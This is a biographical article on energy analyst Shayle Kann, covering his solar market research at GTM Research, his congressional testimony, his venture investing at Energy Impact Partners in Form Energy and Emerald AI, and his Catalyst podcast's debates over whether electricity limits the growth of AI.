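# Shayle Kann: GTM Research, Energy Impact Partners and the Catalyst podcast

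## Early career, GTM Research and The Interchange

Shayle Kann is an American energy analyst, investor and podcast host. In 2009 he joined Greentech Media, a news and research company in Boston, and built its market research arm, GTM Research. He left in 2018 for the venture capital firm Energy Impact Partners. He co-hosted The Interchange, a podcast on the energy business, and now hosts another, Catalyst, where a recurring topic is whether a shortage of electricity limits the growth of AI.

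Kann is from Madison, Wisconsin, according to Watt It Takes' *Shayle Kann, Managing Partner, Energy Impact Partners* (2025), a podcast interview about his career. He earned a degree in psychology, environment and behavior at Pomona College in California, then went to the Australian National University as a Fulbright scholar, as he stated in the House Committee on Natural Resources' *Disclosure Form* (2011). There he studied project finance for renewable energy, in which a bank lends to a single wind or solar farm based mainly on what the farm will earn from selling power, and much less on the company behind it. Before Greentech Media, he also worked at Conservation Services Group, which ClearResult later bought, and at the California Public Utilities Commission, the state's utility regulator. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Shayle Kann*, a biography from his time as a fellow at Columbia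 University, lists both posts without dates.

### The units of the trade

GTM Research measured solar installations in megawatts (MW), a unit of generating capacity, which is the most power that a panel or a power plant can deliver at one moment. A rooftop system comes close to its capacity in full sun and delivers nothing at night. A megawatt is a thousand kilowatts, or a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. In Greentech Media's *GTM Research Goes to DC to Testify For Solar Jobs*, Kann equates the 887 MW of solar panels that Americans installed in 2010 to 160,000 home systems, or about 5.5 kilowatts each. At that size, a megawatt is about 180 roofs and a gigawatt about 180,000. Testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives (2017) contains a similar ratio of 47 GW of solar for 9.1 million homes.

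Load is the demand on the grid from one customer or from all customers together. Suppose a home's solar panels produce four kilowatts at noon while the household uses one. The other three flow out to the grid through the same line that brings power in after dark. These panels are "behind the meter", meaning on the customer's side of the utility's meter, as a battery in the garage would be. A house with no grid connection is "off-grid" and has to supply all its own power. A solar farm that sells its output to a utility is a "utility-scale" plant, and such plants made up most of the capacity that GTM Research counted in its later years.

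### What GTM Research sold

Greentech Media was about two years old when Kann arrived. It published news and ran conferences for the clean energy industry, and its research arm, GTM Research, sold reports and consulting. GTM Research's best-known product was U.S. Solar Market Insight, a quarterly report begun in 2010 with the Solar Energy Industries Association (SEIA), the industry's trade group. Anyone could read the summary, but buyers of the full report also got forecasts for each of 39 states and each type of customer. Installers could use these to choose which state to enter next, and manufacturers could use them to plan sales.

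The forecasts started with data that the analysts collected each quarter from nearly 200 utilities, state agencies, installers and manufacturers, according to SEIA's *Solar Market Insight Report 2016 Year In Review*, which lists Kann among its authors. They estimated the price of a typical system from the wholesale prices of its parts and from interviews with large installers. They then projected demand five years ahead, using different methods for different kinds of solar. Utility-scale plants take years to arrange and involve signed contracts, so the analysts could add up the projects under way and judge how many would finish on time. Rooftop solar has no similar record of contracts, so that forecast depended on state rules about what a household earns for surplus power and on how hard installers found it to win new customers.

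In December 2015 Congress extended the Investment Tax Credit, which let owners of solar projects subtract 30 percent of a project's cost from their tax bill. GTM Research estimated in SEIA's *Solar Market Insight 2015 Q4* that the extension alone would raise solar installations over 2016–2020 by more than 50 percent.

Batteries depended even more on rules, because a battery earns its money from whatever services a grid operator chooses to pay for. Between 2011 and 2015, developers put hundreds of megawatts of batteries on the territory of PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States, because PJM paid well for frequency regulation, the constant small adjustment that keeps supply and demand in balance. PJM then changed its rules, and GTM Research calculated that the revenue of a typical 20 MW battery had fallen by about 86 percent since 2014. Dan Finn-Foley, the firm's storage analyst,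 discussed the result on The Interchange in June 2017. Play Podcasts lists the show's episodes under *Interchange Recharged*. The firm also used surveys to study the "grid edge", the industry's name for equipment and software at the customer's end of the network, including one on why utilities are slow to adopt what startups sell.

GTM Research published the numbers with SEIA, a trade association, which is a reason for some caution. SEIA helped gather the data but took no part in the forecasts.

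### A forecast checked against what was built

In March 2016 GTM Research forecast that the United States would install 16 GW of solar that year, up 119 percent from 2015, with utility-scale plants making up 74 percent of the total (SEIA, 2016). Its previous forecast had been at least 15 GW. The analysts raised it because more projects had signed agreements or begun construction, which made it clearer which ones would go ahead, according to pv magazine's *GTM Research ups 2016 U.S. forecast to 16 GW* (2016).

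The final count was 14.8 GW, so the forecast was about 8 percent too high. Breaking the forecast down by plant type shows where the error was.

| | Forecast, March 2016 | Installed in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Utility-scale | about 11.8 GW | 10.6 GW |
| Homes, businesses and community projects | about 4.2 GW | 4.2 GW |
| Total | 16 GW | 14.8 GW |

Almost all of the error was in utility-scale solar, the best-documented segment. Developers had rushed to sign projects while they expected the tax credit to shrink at the end of 2016, and nearly all of those contracts required the plant to be running by then. Once Congress extended the credit, some developers could take longer, and 4 to 5 GW of projects slipped into 2017. GTM Research knew about the extension when it made the forecast, but it seems to have underestimated how many developers would use the extra time. An 8 percent error is still a good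 result in a market that was doubling, though the forecast looked only nine or ten months ahead.

### Testimony to Congress

Kann gave a longer forecast on September 8, 2011, when he testified before the House Committee on Natural Resources at a hearing on jobs from offshore and renewable energy. In its notice of the hearing, the committee's Republican majority complained that the Obama administration was holding back energy producers (House Committee on Natural Resources, 2011). The hearing also came at an awkward time for the solar industry, because three American panel makers had recently filed for bankruptcy.

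Kann argued that most of the solar industry's value lay outside panel factories. The panel made up less than half the cost of a solar installation. The rest went on things such as mounting structures, labor, legal work and financing, and much of that money stayed in the United States. GTM Research estimated that 73 cents of every dollar Americans spent on solar in 2010 stayed there. The country even ran a solar trade surplus with China of at least $247 million, because it sold China raw silicon and factory machinery and bought finished panels. Kann conceded that American firms would struggle to match China in mass-producing ordinary panels, and he urged Congress to pay for research into new kinds.

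Kann's main request was that Congress extend the Section 1603 program, which paid developers a cash grant in place of a tax credit and was due to expire at the end of 2011. Most solar developers owed too little tax to use the credit, so they brought in outside investors who could. The financial crisis had made those investors scarce, and Congress had responded with the program in 2009. Kann said that more than 10 GW of large projects already had contracts with utilities and that many were waiting only for financing. He admitted that the program was outside the committee's jurisdiction.

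The 73-cent figure is less striking than it sounds, because local labor and legal fees are a large part of the cost of almost anything that gets built. It therefore did little to address the concerns of members who cared about factories. The trade surplus was a stronger point, but Kann acknowledged that it would last only as long as the United States kept its lead in silicon and machinery.

He also predicted that, given the right market conditions, the United States would be installing more than 6 GW of solar a year by 2015, would account for 17 percent of the world's new solar, and would be the largest market in the world. SEIA and GTM Research counted 7.3 GW of U.S. installations in 2015, so he was right about volume, if somewhat cautious. But the American share was only about 12 percent, based on GTM Research's preliminary figure of 59 GW worldwide, reported in pv magazine's *GTM Research*,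 and the country still ranked behind Japan.

Kann's four-year forecast was good for his own country but badly underestimated demand elsewhere. Six gigawatts at 17 percent implied a world market of roughly 35 GW, and the actual market was two-thirds larger. When Kann spoke, Germany and Italy had just accounted for 63 percent of global demand and were slowing down. By 2016 his firm was basing its world forecast on subsidies in China, Japan and Britain.

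### The team and the sale

The research arm grew with the market. The Columbia biography says Kann led a team of 25 analysts, while Canary Media and GreenBiz's *Shayle Kann* both put the team at 30. Both figures may be right, because the staff included consultants as well as analysts, as Energy Impact Partners (2018) noted when it hired him. By 2016 the trade press depended on the firm's figures. pv magazine's *Greentech Media, GTM Research to be acquired by Verisk Analytics* (2016) called the firm "the definitive source of U.S. solar market data", even though pv magazine competed with Greentech Media for readers.

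That article was about the sale of Greentech Media. Some accounts name Verisk Analytics as the buyer and others name Wood Mackenzie, and both are correct because Verisk owned Wood Mackenzie. Verisk, a data company that began in insurance, had bought the energy consultancy in 2015, according to Insurance Journal's *Verisk Analytics Deepens Its Energy Industry Presence with Acquisition of Greentech Media* (2016). On July 19, 2016, Verisk (2016) announced that it would buy Greentech Media and make it part of Wood Mackenzie, but did not disclose the price. Wood Mackenzie's president, Neal Anderson, said clients now expected an energy service to cover solar, storage and smart grids. Verisk has since sold Wood Mackenzie to the investment firm Veritas Capital.

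Kann stayed on after the sale until his move in March 2018, and then became a senior adviser to Wood Mackenzie.

### The Interchange

Greentech Media relaunched The Interchange for the general public on April 14, 2017, after an earlier, less public run. The weekly podcast covered energy technology, finance and regulation, and episodes usually lasted between half an hour and an hour. Kann hosted it with Stephen Lacey, and their guests were outside experts and GTM Research analysts, according to Greentech Media's *The Interchange Podcast*.

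Lacey was a journalist who had started a podcast on the renewable energy business in 2006, as he told an interviewer from the Energy Impact Center. Kann brought market data and forecasts to the show, and sometimes ran interviews by himself. From 2017 he had a similar role on Watt It Takes, a series of live interviews with company founders. For the first few years, he opened each evening with an overview of the guest's industry.

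A June 2017 episode, based on a speech Kann had given at a solar conference, is a fair sample of how he reasons. It distinguished the fortunes of solar companies from the prospects of the technology. Solar companies' shares had fallen, a glut of panels was hurting manufacturers, and even installers, who benefited from cheap equipment, were struggling. Yet the outlook for solar power had never been better. Kann had made the same distinction to Congress six years earlier, when he pointed out that the collapse in panel prices was ruining manufacturers but helping everyone who wanted to install panels.

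That November, Kann's part of an episode covered the "vicious cycle" of low power prices and how to manage it. Wind and solar farms burn no fuel, so they can sell power very cheaply, and when many of them run at once they lower the wholesale price for every plant on the grid, including themselves. For another discussion, he wrote three scenarios for the grid of 2030, which the show billed as fan fiction.

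The Interchange gradually began to reflect Kann's change of job. Greentech Media's *The ‘Climatetech’ Hype Cycle* was an episode in the form of a game, in which players said whether they would buy, sell or hold six industries at different levels of hype. In another episode, Kann interviewed the two founders of a newsletter on climate investment, one of whom worked at Energy Impact Partners. The episode notes disclosed the connection.

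Wood Mackenzie announced in February 2021 that it was closing Greentech Media. Several of the site's journalists started Canary Media that April, as an affiliate of the energy research group RMI. Wood Mackenzie kept The Interchange and was still releasing new episodes in early September. Kann probably left that autumn. On October 9 the show reran an episode he had recorded after the 2020 election, a game called "Would I Lie to You?" Wood Mackenzie later published the show as The Interchange: Recharged.

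## Investing at Energy Impact Partners

Energy Impact Partners (EIP) is a New York venture capital firm that invests in energy companies. It raises money from outside investors, known as limited partners, to buy shares in young private companies. If one of those companies is later sold or goes public, most of the gain goes to the limited partners. EIP raises much of its money from utilities and industrial companies, which may also become customers of the startups it backs.

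Hans Kobler, who once led energy investing at General Electric's venture arm, founded Energy Impact Partners (EIP) in 2015. In October 2025, EIP said it managed more than $4.5 billion and had over 75 corporate partners. It had just closed its largest fund, at $1.36 billion, and had around 80 companies in its portfolio, according to Axios' *VC heavyweight raises $1.36B for latest growth-stage fund* (2025).

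### What the backers want

According to ImpactAlpha's *Energy Impact Partners raises nearly $1.4 billion for third energy transition fund*, EIP asks utilities, technology firms, property owners and other big energy users which new technologies they want, then gives them a chance to invest. This gives backers an early look at equipment they might buy and introduces startups to the kind of customer that is usually slow to deal with new companies, a problem GTM Research had studied in its surveys of utilities.

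When the 2025 fund closed, two of the backers explained why they had invested. Chris Cummiskey of Southern Company, a utility group that helped found EIP, said Southern wanted to find young companies and use their inventions in its own business. Amanda Rome of Xcel Energy, a Minneapolis utility, said such investments would help Xcel serve the rapid growth in AI.

By its own count, Energy Impact Partners (EIP) had helped bring about more than 350 contracts through its network by November 2022, and over $1 billion in business for its portfolio companies. Some of those companies would surely have won some of those customers anyway. ImpactAlpha counts more than 125 deals in EIP's first ten years, with three dozen exits and "a few busts". An exit, meaning a sale or a stock listing, can lose money, so the number of exits is a poor measure of EIP's returns.

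### From research to investing

EIP hired Kann in March 2018 as Senior Vice President of Research and Strategy, based in its new San Francisco office. The job resembled his old one, but with a smaller audience. According to EIP's announcement at the time, he produced market research for its investment team, its portfolio companies and its roughly 14 backers, which already included Southern and Xcel.

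Kann was making investments by November 2020, if Signal, an online database of investors, has its dates right. The earliest deal it lists under his name is an investment in the battery company Form Energy. His title has changed several times, and in *a deep bench with a track record of delivering results*, Energy Impact Partners now lists him as "Managing Partner, Frontier". Latitude Media, which produces Catalyst, still calls him a partner.

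### The Frontier strategy

Kann leads Frontier, EIP's early-stage strategy, with Ashwin Shashindranath, a former Macquarie investor. EIP had become known for backing technology that was ready to use, and Frontier moved the firm into riskier investments. "We're taking big swings at big risks," Kann said in ImpactAlpha's *Energy Impact Partners raises $200 million to target industrial decarbonization*. He expected demand to come from large companies that had pledged to reach net-zero emissions and would have to change how they operated.

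The first Frontier fund opened in January 2022 with a target of $350 million, according to Energy Impact Partners' *EIP Launches New Fund to Scale the Boldest Ideas in Climate Tech*. It closed that November at $485 million, with money from most of EIP's existing corporate backers, and had invested in 12 companies by then. The fund looks for companies whose technology has passed early tests but has yet to work at full commercial scale. Many of them make heavy industrial goods such as cement, fertilizer and hydrogen, where cutting emissions means changing the production process.

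| Company | Business | Kann's documented role |
|---|---|---|
| Form Energy | Batteries that run for 100 hours | Investor, board observer |
| Electric Hydrogen | Low-cost hydrogen from renewable power | Investor, board director |
| Koloma | Exploration for natural hydrogen underground | Investor, board director |
| Sublime Systems | Cement made with electricity | Investor |
| Rondo Energy | Heat storage for factories | Uncertain |
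| Nitricity | Fertilizer made without carbon emissions | Investor, board director |

A board observer attends meetings but, unlike a director, cannot vote on the company's major decisions. Koloma confirms Kann's seat on its website. The other board roles come from The Org, an undated directory, which also lists him as a director of the nuclear developer Elementl Power and an observer at Boston Metal, a steel technology company. EIP credits him with the investments in Form, Electric Hydrogen, Sublime and Nitricity.

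Kann's role in the Rondo investment is less clear. Signal lists it under Kann, but VCDir's *Sam Bursten* credits it to one of his Frontier colleagues. Several people usually work on a venture deal, so both may be right.

Among these companies with available funding totals, Form has raised by far the most, at over $2 billion. Signal lists $82 million for Rondo and $74 million for Nitricity. Those totals may be out of date, since Signal lists only $1.7 billion for Form, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

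### How Form Energy's battery works

Mateo Jaramillo and several partners founded Form in 2017. Its battery discharges by taking in oxygen from the air, which turns iron metal into rust and releases electrons that flow out as current. An electric current recharges the battery by turning the rust back into iron. The battery can discharge for 100 hours, while few large lithium-ion batteries run for more than four to six, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

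Suppose a town gets a steady 300 MW from wind farms, and the wind drops for four days. A 300 MW lithium-ion battery that holds 1.2 gigawatt-hours (GWh) would be empty after four hours. An iron-air battery with the same power output holds 30 GWh, enough to last the four days. Utilities now cover such gaps mostly by burning gas, often in "peaker" plants that stand idle for much of the year. Form presents its battery as a replacement for these plants.

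The main drawback of an iron-air battery is that it returns only about 40 percent of the electricity put into it, compared with about 90 percent for lithium-ion, according to *How Iron-Air Batteries Work (And Why They Matter)* (Ferrell, 2026). To deliver 30 GWh, it has to take in about 75 GWh. The battery could still make sense where surplus wind power is nearly free, but it would be a poor way to store expensive power.

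The low efficiency also makes the battery slow to recharge. If it charges at the same power at which it discharges, 100 hours of output takes 250 hours of charging. A full cycle then lasts about two weeks, so the battery can complete at most 25 a year, while a lithium-ion battery can easily complete one a day. Because each unit of storage earns money far less often, it has to be very cheap to build. Form's target is $20 per kilowatt-hour, which would put a 30 GWh battery at $600 million. The company will not disclose its current costs.

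This reasoning led EIP to invest. Its research team concluded that a grid without carbon emissions would need storage that lasted for days and cost very little to build. In 2022 EIP called Form "the only company" with a suitable product. Form is no longer the only company developing iron-air batteries. The Dutch startup Ore Energy raised $43 million for its own version in August 2026, and an Indian company, Meine Electric, has announced a pilot.

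### Form's orders and delays

Form's largest announced order is a 300 MW, 30 GWh battery for Pine Island, Minnesota, where Google is building a data center. In February 2026 Xcel agreed to install it. Google will pay Xcel to build 1.4 GW of wind and 200 MW of solar, and the battery will store their surplus for periods when they fall short (Spector, *Gigantic Form Energy battery to power Google data center in Minnesota*). Google is the first of the "hyperscalers", the few companies that run the largest data centers, to contract for the technology (Fortune, 2026). In March 2026 Form agreed to supply 12 GWh to Crusoe, which builds data centers for AI.

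Xcel will own the battery, and Google's payments will cover its cost. This protects Xcel's other customers if the battery performs poorly, and it means Form does not have to persuade a bank to lend against an unproven machine.

The deal also looks like a success for EIP's model, since one of its backers is buying from one of its startups, but it is hard to judge how much EIP contributed. Jaramillo said that Xcel had followed Form since its chemistry was "in a very small bucket", so Xcel might have become a customer without an introduction. Xcel may also own a small part of Form through EIP, which would give it a reason to favor the company.

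Form has yet to show that it can deliver on this scale. Its first commercial project is a 150 megawatt-hour battery for Great River Energy, another Minnesota utility, and the Pine Island battery will be 200 times as large. Form first planned to have the Great River battery running in 2023. By October 2024 the date was 2025, according to ABC News' *Climate solution*. It is now 2027. Form also expected batteries elsewhere in Minnesota, in Colorado and in California to start up in 2025, and those must be late too if Great River's is still the first.

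Deliveries to Pine Island should begin in 2028, and the project should be complete by 2031. Form's factory in West Virginia is supposed to be able to make 500 MW of batteries a year by 2028, so this order would take more than half of a year's output. Spector points out that far more makers of new kinds of battery have gone bankrupt than have built a project of several megawatts.

### What investors have paid for Form

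Access IPOs' *Form Energy Stock* has estimates for Form's first seven funding rounds. Energy-Storage.news' *Iron-air US LDES startup Form Energy secures US$750 million Series G financing* has details of the latest round.

| Round | Date | Raised | Estimated valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | September 2017 | $2 million | $12 million |
| Series A | June 2018 | $9 million | $25 million |
| Series B | August 2019 | $40 million | $115 million |
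| Series C | September 2020 | $76 million | $376 million |
| Series D | August 2021 | $240 million | $1.44 billion |
| Series E | October 2022 | $450 million | $1.95 billion |
| Series F | October 2024 | $405 million | $3.42 billion |
| Series G | August 2026 | $750 million | $2.5 billion |

Investors valued Form at $1.75 billion before the round (its "pre-money" valuation), and the last valuation adds the new money to that figure. Form's pre-money valuation had been about $3 billion in 2024, so it fell by roughly 40 percent. Over a similar period, Form's backlog of orders grew from about 20 GWh to 80 GWh.

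An unnamed investor in the round told Latitude Media that the lower price did not reflect a loss of faith in the technology. The person said investors had become preoccupied with AI and did not see Form as a direct beneficiary of it, which left less money for companies like Form. Form has also outgrown most venture funds but still needs a lot of money for its factory. Companies at that stage used to raise it on the stock market, and Form reportedly plans to list its shares in 2027. But the unnamed investor had just bought shares and so had reason to defend them, and years of delays would make most buyers want a discount.

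EIP took part in the latest round, and Signal lists Kann on the Series C, E and F. Access IPOs puts the Series C share price at $6.33. At the Series F price of $24.18, Form would have had about 141 million shares, so a $1.75 billion valuation works out to roughly $12 a share. By this rough estimate, EIP's first shares have nearly doubled in value, while those bought in 2022 have lost about a third and those bought in 2024 about half. The estimate excludes any contract terms that protect earlier investors when the price falls.

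### Emerald AI

EIP has also invested in Emerald AI, whose software lets a data center cut its power use when the grid is under strain. On March 31, 2026, Emerald announced that it had raised $25 million in a round led by EIP (Blum, 2026, *Emerald AI and Nvidia aim to offer the fast pass*). The $25 million is the total from all investors, including the chipmaker Nvidia and the equipment manufacturers Siemens and GE Vernova.

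Kann's own role in the deal is less certain. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported in February that EIP was investing through the Frontier Fund with Kann as lead partner. Both companies declined to comment. Signal also lists the deal under his name.

EIP invested again in August 2026, when Emerald raised $150 million. One of the round's two lead investors was Energize Capital, a Chicago firm called Energize Ventures until 2023. It is separate from EIP, though people sometimes confuse the two because of its name.

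The August round valued Emerald at $1.05 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Data center power startup Emerald AI raises $150M at $1.05B valuation* (2026). Axios had reported about $250 million in February, so the valuation had roughly quadrupled in six months. Form's valuation had just fallen, even with Google as a customer. The contrast fits the unnamed investor's account that investors pay more for anything close to AI, although software is also much cheaper to expand than a battery factory.

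Emerald's product is most valuable where data centers struggle to get enough electricity, so Kann's firm has a financial interest in one of the main questions he discusses on Catalyst.

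## Catalyst and the question of whether power limits AI

Catalyst is a weekly podcast in which Kann interviews a guest about energy or climate technology, usually for 30 to 50 minutes. It began in autumn 2021, just after he and Stephen Lacey left The Interchange. According to Spector's *Energy audio stars Stephen Lacey and Shayle Kann launch podcasts with Canary*, Lacey's studio, Post Script Media, produced it with Canary Media. The plan was to go beyond wind, solar and batteries to cover technologies that were harder to finance, such as clean steel and carbon removal.

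Canary was still a co-producer in October 2022, but by July 2024 the episode notes collected in MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast Catalyst with Shayle Kann* no longer mentioned it. Latitude Media now produces the show, with Lacey as executive editor.

### How data centers became a regular subject

In autumn 2022 Kann was interviewing people about soil carbon and European hydrogen. By mid-2024 he had made an episode on what drives data centers' demand for power. In another, Latitude Media's *Can chip efficiency slow AI's energy demand?*, he asked Christian Belady, a former Microsoft vice president, that question. An episode on the "watt-bit spread", a theory of what electricity is worth to AI companies, followed on December 5, 2024. In March 2025 his guest was a skeptic of the demand forecasts.

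On July 31, 2025, Catalyst covered PJM, the eastern grid operator. PJM holds auctions to pay power plants to be available in a future year, and prices in the latest auction had just set a record. On January 15, 2026, in Latitude Media's *2026 trends*, Kann and the energy analyst Nat Bullard discussed the surge in requests to connect large loads in Texas and the backlog of orders for gas turbines.

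The podcast directories Metacast and Podurama (both *Catalyst with Shayle Kann*) and Ivy.fm (*Podcasts about shayle kann*) list enough dated episodes for a rough count.

| Period | Episodes | About data center power | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 24 to December 26, 2024 | 19 | 2 | 11% |
| June 19 to December 11, 2025 | 29 | 8 | 28% |
| January 2 to May 28, 2026 | 22 | 7 | 32% |

The totals include reruns and sponsored episodes, and one or two cases could be counted either way. The share roughly tripled, but most episodes still covered other topics, including fertilizer, nuclear waste and driverless trucks.

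### The watt-bit spread

Brian Janous ran energy at Microsoft for more than a decade, then co-founded Cloverleaf Infrastructure, which develops sites with power for data centers. He coined the term "watt-bit spread" for the gap between what a data center's computing is worth and what its electricity costs. The name comes from the "spark spread", the gap between what a power plant pays for gas and what it earns from the electricity. In Latitude Media's *Explaining the ‘Watt-Bit Spread’*, Janous argued that the watt-bit spread had become enormous because AI had raised the value of power while utilities' prices had barely moved.

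One megawatt of computing that runs all year uses 8,760 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity, which would cost about $876,000 at an illustrative price of $100 per MWh. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the basic cost of computing at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt and says Anthropic's revenue has gone as high as $50 million per megawatt (quoted in Tunguz, 2026). Both of Patel's figures appear to be annual.

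| | Per megawatt, per year | Per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, at the assumed price | $0.88 million | $100 |
| All computing costs | $10–15 million | $1,140–1,710 |
| Revenue, at the high end | $50 million | $5,700 |

The spread is therefore about $5,600 per MWh. The company also has to pay for chips and buildings, so most of that is not profit. But it has at least $4,000 per MWh after all computing costs, so it could pay many times the normal price for power and still have money left.

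The result depends much more on revenue than on the price of electricity. Doubling the price of power would add costs of less than 2 percent of revenue, while a 70 to 80 percent fall in revenue would eliminate the margin. Kann raised this risk when he asked Janous whether the spread might be "artificially inflated" by a boom. Janous thought this was possible but expected demand for computing to exceed the available power until at least 2030.

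The AI company may not keep the margin either. SemiAnalysis' *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* reports that large blocks of computing that will be available soon rent for up to $50 billion per gigawatt a year. At $50 million per megawatt, that rent would take all of the revenue in the table. SemiAnalysis estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic can earn more than twice as much on newer chips, but that figure comes from its own model of the business.

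Janous was most interested in timing. A utility charges the same for power in 2027 as in 2030, so it has no reason to hurry or to keep spare transformers in stock. A three-year delay could cost an AI company far more than the transformers would. Janous therefore proposed an "advanced grid tariff", under which data centers would pay extra for equipment that got them connected sooner. He pointed out that a gigawatt data center cost about $25 billion, so a $1 billion bill for grid work would be only 4 percent of that.

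Kann objected that power lines and plants last 20 to 40 years, while Janous was confident of a shortage only until 2030. By the time a utility had built anything, it might collect the high price for only two or three years. Janous replied that customers would pay the premium only for early delivery, and would go on paying normal rates afterward because data centers rarely shut down. His answer depends on the AI industry still needing all those data centers after the rush, which a cautious utility would doubt.

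Some buyers had doubts too. Janous said large technology companies were sure AI would be a huge market but unsure of their own share, and hesitated when a utility asked them to commit billions. At the other extreme, "two guys with a truck" could join a utility's waiting list for $10,000. Requests for power were therefore a poor guide to how much would be used.

### Efficiency and the skeptic's case

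AI might also need less power than people expect. When Kann interviewed Belady in 2024, Nvidia had just announced a chip that it said was 25 times as energy-efficient as its predecessor. The question was whether data centers would use such chips to save electricity or to do more computing.

Jonathan Koomey, a former scientist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, has studied this question since the 1990s. In Latitude Media's *A skeptic’s take on AI electricity load growth*, released on March 6, 2025, he recalled an earlier scare from around 2000, when two forecasters claimed that computers used 13 percent of American electricity and that the internet would need half of it within ten years. Koomey's team measured computers' actual share at 3 percent.

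Data centers' electricity use doubled between 2000 and 2005. But from 2010 to 2018 their computing output grew about sixfold while their electricity use rose by only 6 percent, so the energy needed for each unit of computing fell by more than four-fifths. Much of the saving came from moving work out of inefficient corporate server rooms into hyperscale data centers. Kann pointed out that the industry could not make that move twice. Koomey thought better software, algorithms and specialized chips could still cut energy use by orders of magnitude, and that companies had hardly tried because power had been easy to get. He said the designers of a supercomputer at Berkeley had asked for 40 megawatts. The lab's director refused, and they came back with a design that used 16 or 18.

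Two months before the episode, the Chinese company DeepSeek had matched leading AI models with much less computing. Energy stocks fell, then recovered as investors decided that cheaper AI would lead people to use more of it. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, or the rebound effect. Koomey replied that rebound effects are usually small, around 10 to 20 percent. People with efficient cars drive a little more, but not enough to cancel out the fuel savings.

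Cars are a weak comparison, because drivers have limited time and fuel is only part of the cost of driving. DeepSeek had cut the need for chips as well as power, which lowers the whole cost of AI. Kann's own argument was more modest than the paradox and did not require infinite demand. He said demand only had to exceed what the suppliers of transformers, labor, power and chips could support, and he thought it would for at least a few years.

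In about early 2024, Kann had bet a friend that American data center capacity, then around 20 GW, would more than double by 2030. Koomey would not take a side. He said another doubling would not surprise him, but growth would probably level off after that. He also said that if data centers went from 5 to 10 percent of the country's electricity use in five years, they would add only about 1 percent a year to total demand, which he called manageable.

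The bet has gone in Kann's favor. By March 2026, Patel estimated American capacity at 75 GW, with another 20 GW due that year, according to Kandek (2026), in *Dylan Patel from SemiAnalysis at Dwarkesh*. Differences in how analysts count capacity are unlikely to explain so wide a gap. Koomey's warning about longer forecasts still stands. The International Energy Agency published two estimates of global data center electricity use in 2022, a year already past, and the first was 50 percent higher than the second. Kann accepts Koomey's point, saying in Latitude Media's *Five big questions about the future of energy* that forecasts of power demand in 2035 were uncertain by an order of magnitude.

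### Power plants, wires or chips

"Power" can mean several things, and Kann specifies which he thinks is scarce. In Latitude Media's *Inside the AI power wars*, recorded in mid-2026, he debated this with Jeremie Eliahou Ontiveros of SemiAnalysis. Ontiveros argued that the country was not building enough power plants. AI companies were adding tens of gigawatts of data centers a year, and Anthropic alone wanted to go from 1.5 GW at the end of 2025 to more than 10 GW in 2027. He said that for such a company, "power is revenue." A utility might promise a developer a gigawatt by 2027, then two months later offer a tenth of that in 2029 and the rest in 2042.

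Kann thought the network that carries power was a tighter limit than generation. A new plant does not help a data center whose local substation is full, and a high-voltage transformer can take three years to arrive. He offered to bet that the grid would add far more generation than Ontiveros expected, guessing it would add 30 to 35 GW a year by 2027 or 2028, counting solar and batteries only for what they could reliably deliver. Ontiveros called these "rookie numbers" compared with the growth of data centers. Kann conceded that if the industry built 50 GW of data centers a year, even the additions he predicted would not be enough.

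Evidence from Texas partly supports both men, because the delays in connecting data centers are real but the waiting list greatly exaggerates demand. SemiAnalysis found that developers there were asking to connect tens of gigawatts of data centers a month, while just over one gigawatt had won approval in a year, as quoted in OODA Loop's *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*. But in February 2026 Kann and Paul Segal, who runs the power company LS Power, discussed why 10 GW of expected load did not appear during a Texas winter storm.

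Patel, Ontiveros's boss, says power is not the main limit in the long run. He expects chip-making capacity to run short first, because chip factories depend on machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can supply. The two views are compatible if data centers can make their own electricity. Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, expect more than half of new American data center capacity to rely on behind-the-meter power by 2028. If that happens, a slow grid will make AI more expensive and determine who can build first, but the supply of chips may limit how much is built in total.

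### Who gains from talk of a shortage

Almost everyone who talks about the power bottleneck has money at stake in it. In November 2025 Shanu Mathew, a portfolio manager at the investment bank Lazard, posted an analysis of these interests on X, and Kann invited him to discuss it on the show. At the start of the episode, which Latitude Media released on December 4, Kann said that power was clearly a bottleneck for data centers, but that it could also become "a comfortable scapegoat" if AI ran into other trouble.

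Hyperscalers have the most complicated interests. They would rather own their data centers, but a power plant or grid connection commits them for 10 or 20 years, and they do not know how much AI they will sell. If they talk up the shortage, other developers may take the risk for them. If those developers build too much, the hyperscalers can rent the surplus cheaply. According to Mathew, Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, had said something close to this in an interview.

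Kann added that a power shortage is a convenient explanation for slow growth, because it implies that customers still want the product. He also saw a reason for hyperscalers to keep quiet. They can afford to order turbines years ahead, so scarcity hurts their smaller rivals more. On balance, he guessed that they would prefer the problem solved.

The incentive for companies that make electrical equipment or build data centers is that a shortage brings them more orders and lets them charge more. Mathew cited the equipment makers Vertiv and Eaton, whose backlogs had grown by about 30 and 20 percent in a year. Owners of land with a grid connection also gain, since buyers pay more to avoid waiting for a connection.

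Nvidia needs enough power for its sales to grow, because a company without power cannot use more chips, but it benefits if power stays tight. A customer with a fixed supply of electricity wants the most computing from each watt, and Nvidia says its chips provide it. If power were plentiful, the customer might choose a cheaper, less efficient chip.

Utilities earn a regulated return on what they build, so they benefit when demand grows, but they are also blamed for slow connections and higher bills. Mathew noticed that they were boasting less about the size of their waiting lists and talking more about costs and deadlines.

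The companies with a reason to play down the problem also profit from scarcity, or from cheap gas. Independent power producers, such as Constellation, own plants and sell the output at market prices. A shortage raises those prices, but a rush to build new plants would lower them. Mathew pointed out that Constellation's chief executive had been telling investors that prices were too low to justify new gas plants and that data centers could instead cut their power use at peak times. Companies that drill for gas have a similar reason to fear a rush of new supply.

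Gas exporters buy fuel in the United States and sell it at higher prices in Europe and Asia. Kann thought they should welcome talk of a shortage, because it would encourage drilling and keep gas cheap. Mathew agreed that they wanted more drilling, but not many new power plants competing for the same gas.

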